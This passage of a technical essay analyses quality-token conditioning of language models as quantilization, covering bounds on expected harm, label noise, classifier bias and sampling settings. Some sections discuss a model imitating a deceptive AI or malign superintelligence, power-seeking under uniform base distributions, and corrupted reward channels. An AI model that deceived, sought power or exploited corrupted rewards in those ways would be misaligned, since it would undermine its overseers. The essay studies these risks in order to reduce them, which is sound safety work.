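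A reader of *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raised a different worry, that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost of an action has no upper bound. Jermyn agreed and doubted that useful bounds exist. But the theorem only requires the average cost under the base distribution to be finite, so individual costs can be arbitrarily large. For example, if a text costs 2^n units with probability 1/4^n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and nothing otherwise, costs have no upper bound, but the average is 1 and the limit at q = 0.05 is 20.

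The objection still holds in practice, because nobody can estimate an average that depends on events too rare to observe. A text that does a billion units of damage and occurs once in a billion samples adds 1 to the base cost. A reviewer who samples a million texts has a 99.9% chance of never seeing it. The formula for the limit would still be correct, but the developer would apply it to an estimate of the base cost that leaves this text out.

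The limit also requires a text to do the same harm in the model's output as in the corpus. In the corpus, a fatally wrong dose might appear in a crime novel, where it hurts nobody. If a model writes the same sentence to a patient, its cost is much higher. The token can't make the sentence more than 1/r times as likely after a given prompt, but the developer has to work out the base cost from how people will use the output, because the harm the original text did on the web may be a poor guide.

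### Power and safety

Jermyn questions how useful the limit is, objecting that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. A model that imitates good human authors is unlikely to do anything catastrophic, but it is also unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in its base distribution. A smaller q makes rare outputs more likely, including the dangerous ones. The gain in power also looks modest, since selection at q = 0.05 provides log₂ 20 bits, or about 4.3.

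The objection is right about the worst case. The limits on harm and benefit both grow as 1/q, so the developer can't raise one without raising the other. But the actual multipliers depend on what share of the harms and benefits passes the threshold. If 80% of the useful explanations in a corpus pass and 10% of the fraud does, then at q = 0.05 useful explanations become 16 times as common and fraud twice as common. A reasonably good score can therefore increase benefits more than harms. However, nobody can check this for harms that nobody can identify, and those harms are the reason people want a quantilizer.

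The reader who thought quantilizers should compete with systems other than generative models also expected the purely statistical trade-off to be fairly unimportant. The reader thought the greater danger was that the training distribution was never safe. The reader took the need to draw many samples more seriously, but suggested avoiding it by training a second model on the filtered output.

Jermyn argues that a distribution of human text could be unsafe because, as q shrinks, the model may move from imitating a capable biologist to imitating biologists too capable to exist, or a deceptive AI that pretends to be one. Marks suggested asking only for fairly good research and letting the model's standard for "fairly good" rise as it trains on its own output. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* takes this approach, which changes the base distribution itself. Jermyn thought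 that gradual improvement might avoid a sudden switch to imitating an AI, but found this little comfort because it could also lead from an average human to a dangerous model.

### Which authors the good token selects

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) develops the worry about authors at length. It treats a language model as a predictor that infers what kind of writer would have produced the text so far. Its example is a request for an exceptionally strong game of chess, which would almost certainly have come from very strong human players in 1990 and from a computer by 2022. As AI systems improve, asking a model for unusually good work makes it more likely to imitate an AI, and that AI may not be safe.

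For an exact quality token, Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect. If a kind of author wrote a share a of the corpus, and a fraction m of that author's texts pass the threshold, then its share under the good token is

$$P(\text{author} \mid \text{good}) = \frac{a \times m}{q}$$

The limit on harms also applies to an author's share of the output. At q = 0.05, an AI that wrote 1% of the corpus would account for 10% of the output if half its text passed, and 20%, the maximum, if all of it passed.

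Hubinger and colleagues worry most about authors that may not be in the corpus. A good predictor should give some small probability to the possibility that a malign superintelligence already exists and can fake any text. Asking for text less likely than that is dangerous, because the superintelligence becomes its best explanation. Suppose the predictor puts this probability at 1 in 10,000. Under a token with q = 0.05, the chance of imitating the superintelligence is at most 0.2%. After a prompt for which only 0.1% of continuations qualify, the chance could reach 10%. If humans would meet a request only once in a million times, the chance rises to about 99%. A top share of 5% is therefore a mild request, and most of the danger comes from combining it with an extraordinary prompt.

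There is little evidence that models reason this way. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a GPT-3.5 model wrote an article about AI and attributed it at the end to "an AI writer". When they asked the same model for the author at the start, it named someone called Sophia. They acknowledge that the model may have learned to describe itself as an AI from later training rather than from the corpus. The chess argument is sound for an ideal predictor, but it is unclear how closely it describes real models under a quality token.

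One of their suggestions is to ask for less. A developer would try a series of increasingly unlikely requests, measure how much the output improves, and stop when it no longer does, since going further adds risk for no benefit. For a quality token, this means choosing the largest q that gives acceptable text. Hubinger and colleagues like decision transformers for a related reason, which is that the user can request a particular level of reward. They describe this as treating the model as a quantilizer. But the user can also request far more reward than appears in the model's training data. A two-token scheme makes this mistake less likely, because the good token always refers to a share of the text in the corpus.

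### Base distributions that favor power

A quantilizer can also inherit undesirable tendencies from a base distribution even if nobody planted anything harmful in it. Turner and Tadepalli prove a result of this kind for a quantilizer whose base distribution gives every option the same probability. They compare a small set of outcomes with a larger set that contains n copies of it, and consider every way of rearranging the utilities among the outcomes. The quantilizer prefers the larger set in at least n times as many of these arrangements as it prefers the smaller one. An agent usually has more outcomes available if it stays active and keeps its options open, so for most goals the quantilizer will tend to do that, which Turner and Tadepalli call seeking power.

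Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man, where the player can either die to a ghost or stay alive and eat a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A quantilizer with q = 1/3 picks the best outcome, which is a fruit in four of the six. With q = 2/3, it chooses evenly between the best two outcomes. Both are fruits in two of the six assignments, and in the other four one is a fruit and the other is death, so the quantilizer is never more likely to die than to eat a fruit.

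This is consistent with the limit on expected cost. Staying alive already makes up two thirds of the base distribution, so dividing by q gives at least 2/3, and more than 1 for any q below 2/3. Power-seeking is so common in the base distribution that the limit barely restricts it. MIRI hoped that a quantilizer's base distribution would make strategies such as seizing resources rare, but a distribution that is uniform over outcomes does not make them rare.

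Text corpora are very far from uniform, since a uniform distribution over strings of tokens would be almost entirely gibberish. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a quality token produces power-seeking text, only that random selection from the top share isn't protective by itself. The protection comes from the base distribution, so someone has to check what that distribution contains.

### When the corpus includes AI writing

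Taylor suggested using the actions a human would be likely to take as a trustworthy base distribution. Older web text roughly fits that description, but a recent crawl also contains language model output. The limit still holds, because the proof doesn't depend on who wrote the corpus. But the base cost now includes harms from AI writing, so a developer can't estimate it from experience of human authors alone.

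Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems wrote 30% of a corpus, and that 1 in 10,000 AI texts is harmful, compared with 1 in 100,000 human texts. The combined base rate is 3.7 in 100,000. At q = 0.05, the limit rises from 1 in 5,000 for human text alone to about 1 in 1,350 for the whole corpus. If AI text were safer than human text, the limit would fall.

The token may also select AI text more often than human text, since a classifier that rewards fluency might score it higher. If AI systems wrote 30% of the corpus, 10% of their texts pass, and q is 0.05, then they wrote 60% of the labelled text. Compared with human writing alone, the density ratio has no limit, because some AI texts have essentially no chance of coming from a human. Anyone who says that a quality token keeps a model within 20 times the risk of human writing is assuming that humans wrote the corpus.

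Hubinger and colleagues consider training only on text from before AI writing became common, or removing AI text from the corpus. The first option gives up newer data, and they see several problems with the second. If the filter misses some AI text, the model won't learn that AI text never appears. Nobody can be sure what the model will infer from the filtering, and a sufficiently capable AI could influence what humans write. An imperfect filter is still useful for a limit on ordinary harms, because it brings the base distribution closer to one that people understand.

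They also propose recording the source and date of each text in the training data, so that a user can condition on them. Using the quality token together with a marker for known human origin would select passages that are both good and written by humans. In the example above, these make up 2% of the corpus, so the factor is 50 relative to the whole corpus. Relative to the human texts alone, it is 35, because only about 2.9% of them reach the threshold. To lower this to 20, the developer would have to set the threshold at the score that 5% of the human texts reach.

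## What noisy and mistaken labels do to the target

So far, a text has carried the good token if and only if its score reached the threshold. Real labels don't always follow this rule, because raters disagree and classifiers misjudge unusual documents. Training on such labels changes the model's target, but Bayes' rule still gives the new target exactly.

### A target for any set of labels

Let a(x) be the chance that text x receives the good token. Exact labels make it 1 at or above the threshold and 0 below, while labelling errors can give it any value in between. The token frequency, g, is the fraction of training text that carries the token:

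$$g = \sum_x p(x)\,a(x)$$

A perfectly trained model given the good token then samples from

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(x)\,a(x)}{g}$$

Each text's density ratio is a(x)/g. Because a(x) is a probability, this can't be more than 1/g, and the limit on expected cost follows as it did for exact labels:

$$E_{\text{good}}[c] = \sum_x \frac{p(x)\,a(x)}{g}\,c(x) \;\le\; \frac{E_p[c]}{g}$$

The proof assumes nothing about the labels except that a(x) never exceeds 1. It still holds if raters are careless, the classifier is broken, or a saboteur relabels the whole corpus. A saboteur who adds new texts, however, changes the base distribution. The developer can find g by counting tokens, without knowing how much of the corpus is actually good.

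Labeling errors can lower the quality of the model's text without changing the bound on expected cost. If a sign error in a script puts the good token on the worst-scoring 5% of the corpus, the token's frequency is still 0.05 and the expected cost is still at most 20 times the base cost, but the model now writes text like the worst in the corpus.

Errors can also loosen the limit. If a classifier marks only a tenth of the top 5% and nothing else, g is 0.005 and the limit is 200 times the base cost. If it always marks the same tenth, those texts do become 200 times as likely. If it instead misses good texts at random, a(x) is 0.1 for each of them and the density ratio is 0.1/0.005, or 20, the same as with exact labels.

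### Random errors

Let h be the hit rate, the share of truly top text that gets the token, and e the false-alarm rate, the share of all other text that gets it by mistake. Suppose that errors fall at random within each group. Then g = hq + e(1 − q), and the target splits into two parts:

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{e}{g}\,p(x) + \frac{(h-e)\,q}{g}\,Q_q(x)$$

Here Q_q is the exact quantilizer with top share q. Sampling from this target is the same as tossing a weighted coin to choose between the base distribution and Q_q, then drawing from the one chosen.

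Suppose the top-quality token is attached to 90% of the texts in the top 5% and, by mistake, to 5% of all other texts. The token then appears on 0.045 + 0.0475 = 0.0925 of the corpus. Sampling under it is equivalent to drawing from the base distribution 54% of the time and from the quantilizer 46% of the time. About 49% of all samples are truly from the top 5%, because a few of the base draws are also top texts. Each top text is 9.7 times as likely as in the corpus, down from 20 times with exact labels, and every other text is about half as likely instead of impossible.

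| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Token frequency | Samples truly in the top 5% | Largest density ratio | Limit from token frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.05 | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.025 | 100% | 20 | 40 |
| 90% | 1% | 0.0545 | 83% | 16.5 | 18.3 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.0925 | 49% | 9.7 | 10.8 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.235 | 19% | 3.8 | 4.3 |

Labeling ordinary text as top-quality distorts the target far more than failing to label top-quality text, because there is 19 times as much ordinary text to mislabel. If the labeler misses a random half of the top-quality text, the target stays the same, but the model has fewer examples to learn from.

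Noise of this kind moves the target closer to the base distribution, which makes the model safer in the worst case, but it is an inefficient way to get that safety. With exact labels, the developer could mark the top 10.3% of the corpus and have the same largest density ratio of 9.7. Every sample would then come from the top 10.3%, whereas with the noisy labels about half come from the bottom 95%.

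### Noise in the score

Labelling errors usually depend on the text's quality. A text just below the threshold is much more likely to pass by mistake than a terrible one. To model this, suppose that true quality has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the score equals true quality plus independent normal noise with the same variance. The developer puts the token on the texts with the top 5% of scores.

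The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the threshold is 1.645 × √2, or about 2.33. A text of true quality z passes if its noise is at least 2.33 − z, so its chance of passing rises smoothly with z instead of jumping at a sharp cut-off.

| True quality, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of the good token | Density ratio with noise | Density ratio with exact labels |
|---|---|---|---|
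| 0 | 1% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 9% | 1.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 37% | 7.4 | 20 |
| 3 | 75% | 15.0 | 20 |
| 4 | 95% | 19.1 | 20 |

With exact labels, the top 5% averages 2.06 standard deviations above the mean in true quality. The noisy score has a correlation of 1/√2 with true quality, so the top 5% by that score averages 2.06/√2, or 1.46. The token's frequency is still 0.05, so the developer gets less quality under the same limit on harm.

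Only about 40% of the labelled texts are truly in the top 5%, compared with 49% in the example with random errors. Yet average quality is higher, at 1.46 against 0.95, because most of the wrongly labelled texts fall just below the cutoff. The share of correct labels is therefore a poor guide to output quality unless the developer also knows how bad the mistakes are.

### Systematic error

If a classifier makes the same mistakes every time, its labels are not random. For every text, a(x) is 0 or 1, so the model is still an exact quantilizer with top share g, but it quantilizes a bad score.

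You can't tell this from random noise by the error rates alone. Suppose the hit rate is still 90% and the false-alarm rate 5%, but the false alarms are all one kind of product spam, which makes up 4.75% of the corpus and is always marked by the classifier. That spam then makes up 51% of the model's output, 10.8 times its share of the corpus. If the errors were random, no kind of ordinary text would become more common than it is in the corpus.

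Averaging several labels reduces random error because independent errors tend to cancel. In the normal example, averaging four independent scores raises the mean quality of the top 5% from 1.46 to 1.84. But if half of the noise variance comes from an error that all the scores share, averaging more scores can't raise the mean above 1.68. If they share all of the noise, averaging changes nothing, as happens when the same classifier is run repeatedly on the same text.

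The classifiers that developers use to select educational web pages make errors of this kind. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing their information. All three classifiers they tested gave the rewritten versions higher scores. The average score from FineWeb-Edu, a widely used classifier, rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale from 0 to 5. Depending on the classifier, roughly 5% to 7% of documents crossed the usual threshold of 3 after rewriting. A token based on these scores would therefore partly indicate that a text is written like Wikipedia.

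Much of the error seems to come from the language model that labeled the classifiers' training data. When students rated 100 of the documents by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The typical gap is probably smaller, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose the 100 from documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting. Still, collecting more labels from the same language model would reproduce its bias more precisely.

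Another common method is to train a classifier to tell a small, trusted collection from ordinary web text, then keep the web pages that score highest. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) writes the distribution of the kept pages as the base distribution restricted to scores above a threshold and rescaled, which is the quantilizer's formula. It also shows that an ideal classifier's score rises with the ratio of a text's probability in the trusted collection to its probability in the web corpus. A page can therefore score well by being unlike ordinary web text, even if it isn't typical of the trusted collection.

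Their experiments fit this account. Small models trained on stricter selections generally did better on a test of school science questions, but for most of the trusted collections they eventually became worse at predicting the collection itself. A score can therefore be useful even if it mismeasures what the developer had in mind. *Gaperon* (2025) reports a less welcome result. Researchers hid 35 benchmark documents in a large web corpus and ranked everything with four quality classifiers. The classifiers that made training more efficient generally also ranked the benchmark documents higher. A token based on such a classifier would favor text that resembles exam questions.

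### Luck in the labels

Some labels record how many votes or replies a text received. Those counts depend partly on luck, so the token marks lucky texts as well as good ones.

Researchers have studied this problem in agents that learn to act by conditioning on a requested reward. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster et al., 2022) describes a simple gambling environment in which this method fails even with infinite data. Some of the recorded runs earned a high reward because a bet happened to pay off, and an agent that imitates those runs places the same bet, which may lose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that conditioning on a high return in a random environment favors actions that can return a lot, even if their average return is not high.

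The same thing can happen with text. Suppose a corpus contains equal numbers of cautious and risky investment tips. Every cautious tip returned 5%. One in ten of the risky tips doubled the reader's money, and the rest lost all of it. If the developer marks every tip that returned at least 50%, only risky tips carry the token, and g is 0.05. Under the token, the model writes only risky tips, and a new reader who follows one loses everything nine times out of ten.

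Someone auditing the labelled tips would find nothing wrong, since they all made money. The limit on expected cost still holds, but c(x) has to be the average cost to new readers of text x, because the selection biases the recorded outcomes. By that measure, the chance of total loss rises from 45% in the corpus to 90% under the token.

Russo (2026) explains in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that an agent that imitates successful runs repeats the actions but not the "lucky draws" from its environment. A model that writes alone faces no such draws, so luck can come only from the label.

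Russo also proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate. But if success means passing a threshold, imitation can still lower the average reward, which may be what the designer cares about. In Russo's illustration, an agent chooses among 100 options with random rewards between 0 and 1. One option almost always gives a reward close to 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5 but often give nearly 0 or nearly 1. A moderately high threshold identifies the reliable option well, but a very high one favors the volatile options. At 0.99, the reliable option passes about 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one about 6.4%. A developer who uses votes as labels also has to choose a threshold, and a smaller top share increases the risk of selecting text that usually gets few votes but occasionally gets very many.

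### Quantilizing a corrupted reward

Taylor proposed quantilizers partly for cases where the score is badly wrong in a few places. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues analysed such a case in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their agent moves between states, each with a true reward from 0 to 1. In a corrupt state, the agent observes a reward that differs from the true one. In their example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

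Their quantilizing agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. They measure its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns per step than an agent that knows the true rewards. The bound on regret rests on these assumptions:

- At most a fraction k of the states are corrupt.
- The agent can reach any state from any other and can stay wherever it likes.
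- High rewards are common. For every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ, so at least half the states are worth 0.5 or more.

Under the last assumption, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states pass the threshold, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most k/(1 − δ). Even if corrupt states are worth nothing, the agent's average true reward is at least

$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{k}{1-\delta}\right)$$

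This is largest at δ = 1 − √k, where regret is at most 1 − (1 − √k)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97, at least 3.2% of states pass, and regret is at most about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, agents that maximize reward can have a regret close to 1. The chance of picking a corrupt state is also at most 3.2%. This is the same limit on expected cost as before, with a base rate of 0.1% divided by a top share of 0.032.

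For a language model, a corrupt state corresponds to a text that the classifier badly overrates. The assumption about moving and staying no longer matters, since the model writes each text from scratch. But good text must still greatly outnumber overrated text. If the classifier overrates 2% of the corpus and the token marks 5% of it, up to 40% of the output could be overrated.

Everitt and colleagues tested the agent on a grid of 25 squares with one corrupt square, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. With four good squares, each worth 0.9, a standard learning algorithm earned an average true reward of 0.009, and the quantilizer with δ = 0.8 earned 0.77. With only one good square, the same quantilizer earned 0.05. Lowering δ to 0.2 raised this to 0.38, about half the result with four good squares.

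Random selection gains nothing if the corrupt states are scattered at random. It helps when the errors lie exactly where a maximizer would look, as they do when texts score highly because of the classifier's errors. If the errors can take any form, no agent can guarantee a worst-case regret below half the largest possible regret. A developer therefore needs some reason to believe that the classifier's worst mistakes are rare in the corpus.

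### Error rates of real classifiers

Published accuracy figures are hard to translate into the quality of labelled text. A classifier in *Beyond Captions* (2026), which sorts biomedical training data into three quality levels, is 92.3% accurate. Its errors are most common for the middle level, and many are probably near misses, as the normal example suggests. But if a developer marked the top 5% of text with a classifier that was wrong on 7.7% of the text in that top 5% and 7.7% of the rest, only 39% of the text marked as top 5% would belong there.

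When good text is rare, a useless classifier can have high accuracy. At q = 0.05, one that never awards the token is 95% accurate. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports a similar result from the construction of an Arabic corpus, where two of three quality classifiers had high accuracy on a sample of web text but didn't correctly identify any high-quality examples.

Safety classifiers can be wrong about most of the text they flag. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) scored the safety of a large pretraining corpus from 0 to 5 and treated the 4.7% of documents with scores of 3 or more as harmful. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, then rated 975 documents that had received the worst score. It agreed with that score for 2.7% of them and rated 61% benign. Typical mistakes included source code and chemical safety data sheets. The gap is very large,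 though some of it could be the stronger model's error.

These false alarms do limited damage if a developer only wants to exclude harmful text, because the good token would still mark about 95% of documents. The model would write fewer safety data sheets under the token. Missed harmful documents matter more. If 1% of a corpus is harmful and the classifier misses a fifth of it, about 0.2% of the output under the good token will be harmful. If it misses half, the share will be about 0.5%. Minder and colleagues checked only documents that the classifier had flagged, so their audit doesn't measure how many harmful documents it missed.

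Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured what label errors do to a trained model. They used a classifier to remove medical text from training data, then flipped some of its decisions at random. The classifier already disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. Even small increases in the error rate made the filtering much less effective, though this effect levelled off at high error rates. Their goal was to remove knowledge, which a quality token doesn't do, so the size of the effect may not carry over to quality tokens.

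### Repairing the labels

A developer can begin by estimating the error rates. If careful readers judge 400 randomly chosen texts with the good token, their estimate of the share that deserves it will usually be within five percentage points of the true share. The hit rate is harder to estimate. In the example with 90% hits and 5% false alarms, only 0.55% of the unlabelled texts are good ones that the classifier missed, so readers would need to judge about 1,800 of them to find ten.

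Software can search for label errors more cheaply, for instance by flagging examples where a trained model gives high probability to a different label. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) tests two such methods but had no set of known errors to check them against, so it could show only whether removing the flagged examples worked better than removing the same number at random. These methods may also miss systematic errors, because a model trained on consistently wrong labels tends to predict those same labels.

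If the errors are random within each group, an ideal model contains enough information to undo them. In the same example, top text is 9.7 times as likely under the token as in the corpus, and other text is about half as likely. A program could compute this ratio for each sample and keep only those with a ratio above 1. This would take about two draws per text, compared with 20 for rejection sampling from the base distribution. But a real model estimates the ratio imperfectly, and the method preserves any systematic error in the labels. Guidance, a sampling technique that exaggerates the difference the token makes, has the same two limitations.

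Requiring two independent labels to agree is often simpler. Two labellers with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would both mark 81% of top text but only 0.25% of the rest. This raises the share of labelled text that is truly in the top 5% from 49% to 94%, but each text has to be labelled twice. The labellers have to make different mistakes, so a human rater and a classifier would be a better pair than two copies of one classifier. Everitt and colleagues prove a related result for agents that can observe a state's reward from several other states. A majority vote is always right if the reward is observed from more than twice as many states as can be corrupt.

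A stricter threshold can also help, but it weakens the limit on harm and leaves less labelled text to learn from. In the normal example, bringing average true quality back up to 2.06 would require marking only the top 0.46% of scores. That would raise the limit from 20 to about 216 times the base model's expected harm and leave less than a tenth as much labelled text. If the false alarms are unrelated to the score, a stricter threshold makes things worse. At q = 0.01, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, only 15% of labelled texts are in the top 1%, and only 19% are in the top 5%.

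Developers who want to exclude harmful text can choose a cautious threshold with much less of a downside. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered dangerous biology out of training data, erred on the side of removing too much. Removing only documents that its classifier rated at least 50% likely to be dangerous took out 2% of the data for the last stage of training. Lowering the threshold to about 1% took out 5%. Rathi and Radford found that cautious thresholds could make even a poor classifier a useful filter for large enough models, though removing more text also made the models somewhat worse at everything else.

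Soft labels keep more of the information in a score. Russo describes a version in which the developer scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and gives each text the good label with a probability equal to its reward. A text's chance of getting the good label then equals its average reward, so luck no longer distorts the target. In the investment example, if the reward is the investment's final value divided by its maximum, cautious tips get the token 52.5% of the time and risky ones 10%. Under the token, the model would then write cautious tips 84% of the time, whereas with the threshold it wrote none.

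Noisy labels make selection much weaker. If each of the ten texts with scores from 1 to 10 gets the top-quality label with probability equal to a tenth of its score, sampling under that label raises the average score from 4.7 to 5.7, compared with 8.6 for the quantilizer with q = 0.1. Russo gives a more extreme case, in which two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating the successes raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

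Labels also improve if raters are asked whether a response is good enough. Many datasets record only which of two responses a rater preferred, and the better of two bad responses may still be bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let raters reject every response, then train a model to estimate how likely a response is to be preferred to rejection. This provides a natural threshold for "good enough", which a ranking alone does not.

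Balancing the numbers of accepted and rejected examples before training a classifier biases its probability estimates, and the bias can be large when good text is rare. If 5% of texts are good and a developer trains the classifier on equal numbers of good and other texts, the classifier will give a probability of 50% to a text whose true chance of being good is 5%. The developer can correct this by dividing the odds by 19. Without that correction, using the probabilities as soft labels would put the good token on far too much ordinary text.

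## Where the trained model and the sampling settings depart from the ideal

Even with exact labels, a real model only approximates the target distribution, and the program that samples from it usually changes the probabilities again. Either departure can break the limit on expected cost.

### Learning error

Next-token training minimizes the KL divergence from the target distribution to the model's distribution. Under the good token, and with m for the model, this is

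$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_x p(x \mid \text{good}) \ln \frac{p(x \mid \text{good})}{m(x \mid \text{good})}$$

The divergence is an average over real text, so it penalizes omissions far more than inventions. If the model gives zero probability to a text that the corpus contains, the divergence is infinite. If it takes 2% of the probability away from real text and gives it to text that the corpus would never contain, the divergence is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02 nats. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, connects this asymmetry to models' tendency to make things up. *Stability as a Liability* (2026) notes that training puts no direct constraint on a model outside its training text. Invented text is penalized only indirectly, because its probability has to come from other text. Its base probability is zero, so its density ratio is unbounded.

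*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) explains why models spread their probability this way. A model can't determine exactly which words are impossible at each point, and training penalizes it heavily for giving almost no probability to a word that then appears. It therefore learns to leave some probability on unlikely words.

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, measured how far trained models depart from the true probabilities by using an artificial language whose probabilities they knew. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web, treated its output as the language, and trained new models on samples from it. The new models gave too little probability to sentences from that language, especially rare ones, and too much to sentences garbled by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting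 and replacing tokens. More training data reduced the error, but the gains levelled off well before 30 million sentences. The models were far smaller than current ones, and nobody can repeat the measurement on human text because its true probabilities are unknown.

For costs between 0 and 1, there is a simple way to add learning error to the limit. The total variation distance, which *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) proposes as a training target less sensitive to outliers, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is also the most probability that the model can have wrongly moved onto any set of texts. Therefore

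$$E_m[c] \;\le\; \frac{E_p[c]}{q} + \mathrm{TV} \;\le\; \frac{E_p[c]}{q} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{2}}$$

The second step uses Pinsker's inequality. For a harm with a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the first term is 0.0002 at q = 0.05. A learning error of 0.02 nats per text can add as much as 0.1, which is 500 times the first term.

Pinsker's inequality is loose for rare harms. Sorting texts into two groups, harmful and harmless, can't increase the KL divergence. So if the ideal probability of harm is 0.0002 and the divergence is 0.02 nats, the model's probability of harm is at most about 0.021. This is much tighter than the 0.1 from Pinsker's inequality, but still about 100 times the original limit.

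An error of 0.02 nats per text is also very small. The error for a text is the sum of the average errors at each token, so a 100-token text would need an error of only 0.0002 nats per token. If the error were 0.02 nats per token, the total would be 2 nats, and Pinsker's inequality would allow an extra cost of 1, which is no guarantee at all. The developer also can't check the error, because the training loss is the learning error plus the natural unpredictability of text, and only the sum is observable.

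These bounds assume that all the misplaced probability lands on harmful text. LeBrun and colleagues' results suggest that much of it lands on garbled text, which is usually harmless, so the increase in harm is probably far smaller. But this smaller estimate depends on a judgment about where the errors fall, which the original limit didn't require.

One version of the limit survives any amount of learning error. Suppose a program uses the good token for a fraction g of its texts and the bad token for the rest. Its output distribution is

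$$m_{\text{mix}}(x) = g\,m(x \mid \text{good}) + (1-g)\,m(x \mid \text{bad})$$

The last term can't be negative, so m(x|good) is at most m_mix(x)/g. The model's expected harm under the good token is therefore at most 1/g times the mixture's, however badly the model has learned. A developer can sample from the mixture and measure its harms, at least the common ones. But the mixture is the model's own writing, which lacks the long record that gives people some reason to trust human text.

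### Fewer examples at a small top share

The average training loss can be low even when the error under a rare token is large. If the good token has frequency g and the learning error averages L over the whole corpus, the error under the good token can be as high as L/g. An average of 0.02 nats allows an error of up to 0.4 nats at g = 0.05 and 20 nats at g = 0.001. A developer should therefore measure the loss separately on texts that carry the token.

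In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) found a similar factor for agents that condition on a requested total reward. Their bound on the reward lost to learning error is inversely proportional to the share of recorded runs that earn the requested total. The part of the bound that depends on the amount of data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of runs, so halving it takes 16 times as many runs. They don't know whether this rate can be improved.

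Conditional training, unlike filtering, also learns from text below the threshold, which can make up for some of the missing examples. Chen and colleagues found a large difference on Atari games when they used only 1% of the available recordings. On Breakout, an imitator trained on the top 10% of the data scored 28.5, one trained on all of it scored 138.9, and the decision transformer scored 267.5. A professional player scores 100 on this scale. Scores varied widely between runs, but in all four games the top-10% imitator did worse than the one trained on all the data, so filtering can evidently lose more than it gains when data are scarce.

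The data problem gets worse as texts get longer if the developer sets a fixed standard. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) trained dialogue models with a token for each range of scores and prompted them with the token for the highest range. It warns that the data required can grow exponentially with the length of the interaction. If each line of code independently has a 99% chance of being free of style errors, 37% of 100-line files are free of them, but only 0.7% of 500-line files are. A percentile threshold avoids this because the top 5% of long files is still 5% of them, though those files meet a lower standard.

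### Temperature and nucleus sampling

Temperature changes each next-token probability from π(v) to a value proportional to π(v)^{1/T}. At T = 1 nothing changes. Suppose that at each of 100 positions the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. At T = 0.7, these become about 0.958 and 0.042. The likelier token becomes only 6.5% more likely at each position, but over 100 positions the likeliest text becomes about 540 times as likely. Its probability rises from 1 in 38,000 to about 1 in 70.

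If these are the probabilities under an exact good token with q = 0.05, that text was 20 times as likely as in the corpus before the temperature was lowered. At T = 0.7 it becomes about 10,800 times as likely, which exceeds the cap of 1/q = 20. Every text the program writes still passes the threshold, because a probability of zero stays zero at any temperature.

Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps tokens with a total probability of at least p and rescales their probabilities, so each step can multiply a token's probability by at most 1/p. Over 100 tokens, this factor can compound to 169 at p = 0.95 and about 37,600 at p = 0.9. The example above reaches the second figure because the top token alone has 90% of the probability, so at p = 0.9 the program writes the same text every time.

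Sharpening can raise or lower the expected harm, because it makes harmful text less likely when it requires an unusual choice of words and more likely when it is the most common continuation. Suppose 60% of the corpus's answers to a medical question repeat a dangerous myth, and the model chooses between the myth and one other answer with a single token. It gives the myth 64% of the time at T = 0.7, and every time with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

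There is still good reason to truncate, because a real model gives some probability to implausible tokens by mistake. Aboulalaâ considers a model that puts 3% of its probability on such tokens at each step. Over 500 tokens it is almost certain to pick at least one, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token. Plain sampling preserves the cap for an ideal model but lets a real model's learning errors into the text. A compromise would be to truncate much less, removing only the least likely tokens, totaling at most 0.1% of the probability at each step. This can make a 100-token text at most 11% more likely. Whether it removes enough of the errors depends on the model.

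Aboulalaâ reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set the temperature to 1 by default in their APIs, while DeepSeek recommends 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. Some recent models accept only the default setting. A temperature of 1 does not guarantee that a model's output matches a corpus, because later training may have sharpened the model's probabilities.

### Guidance

Classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of a token or prompt. In the form that *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) gives for language models, applied to a quality token, the guided distribution is

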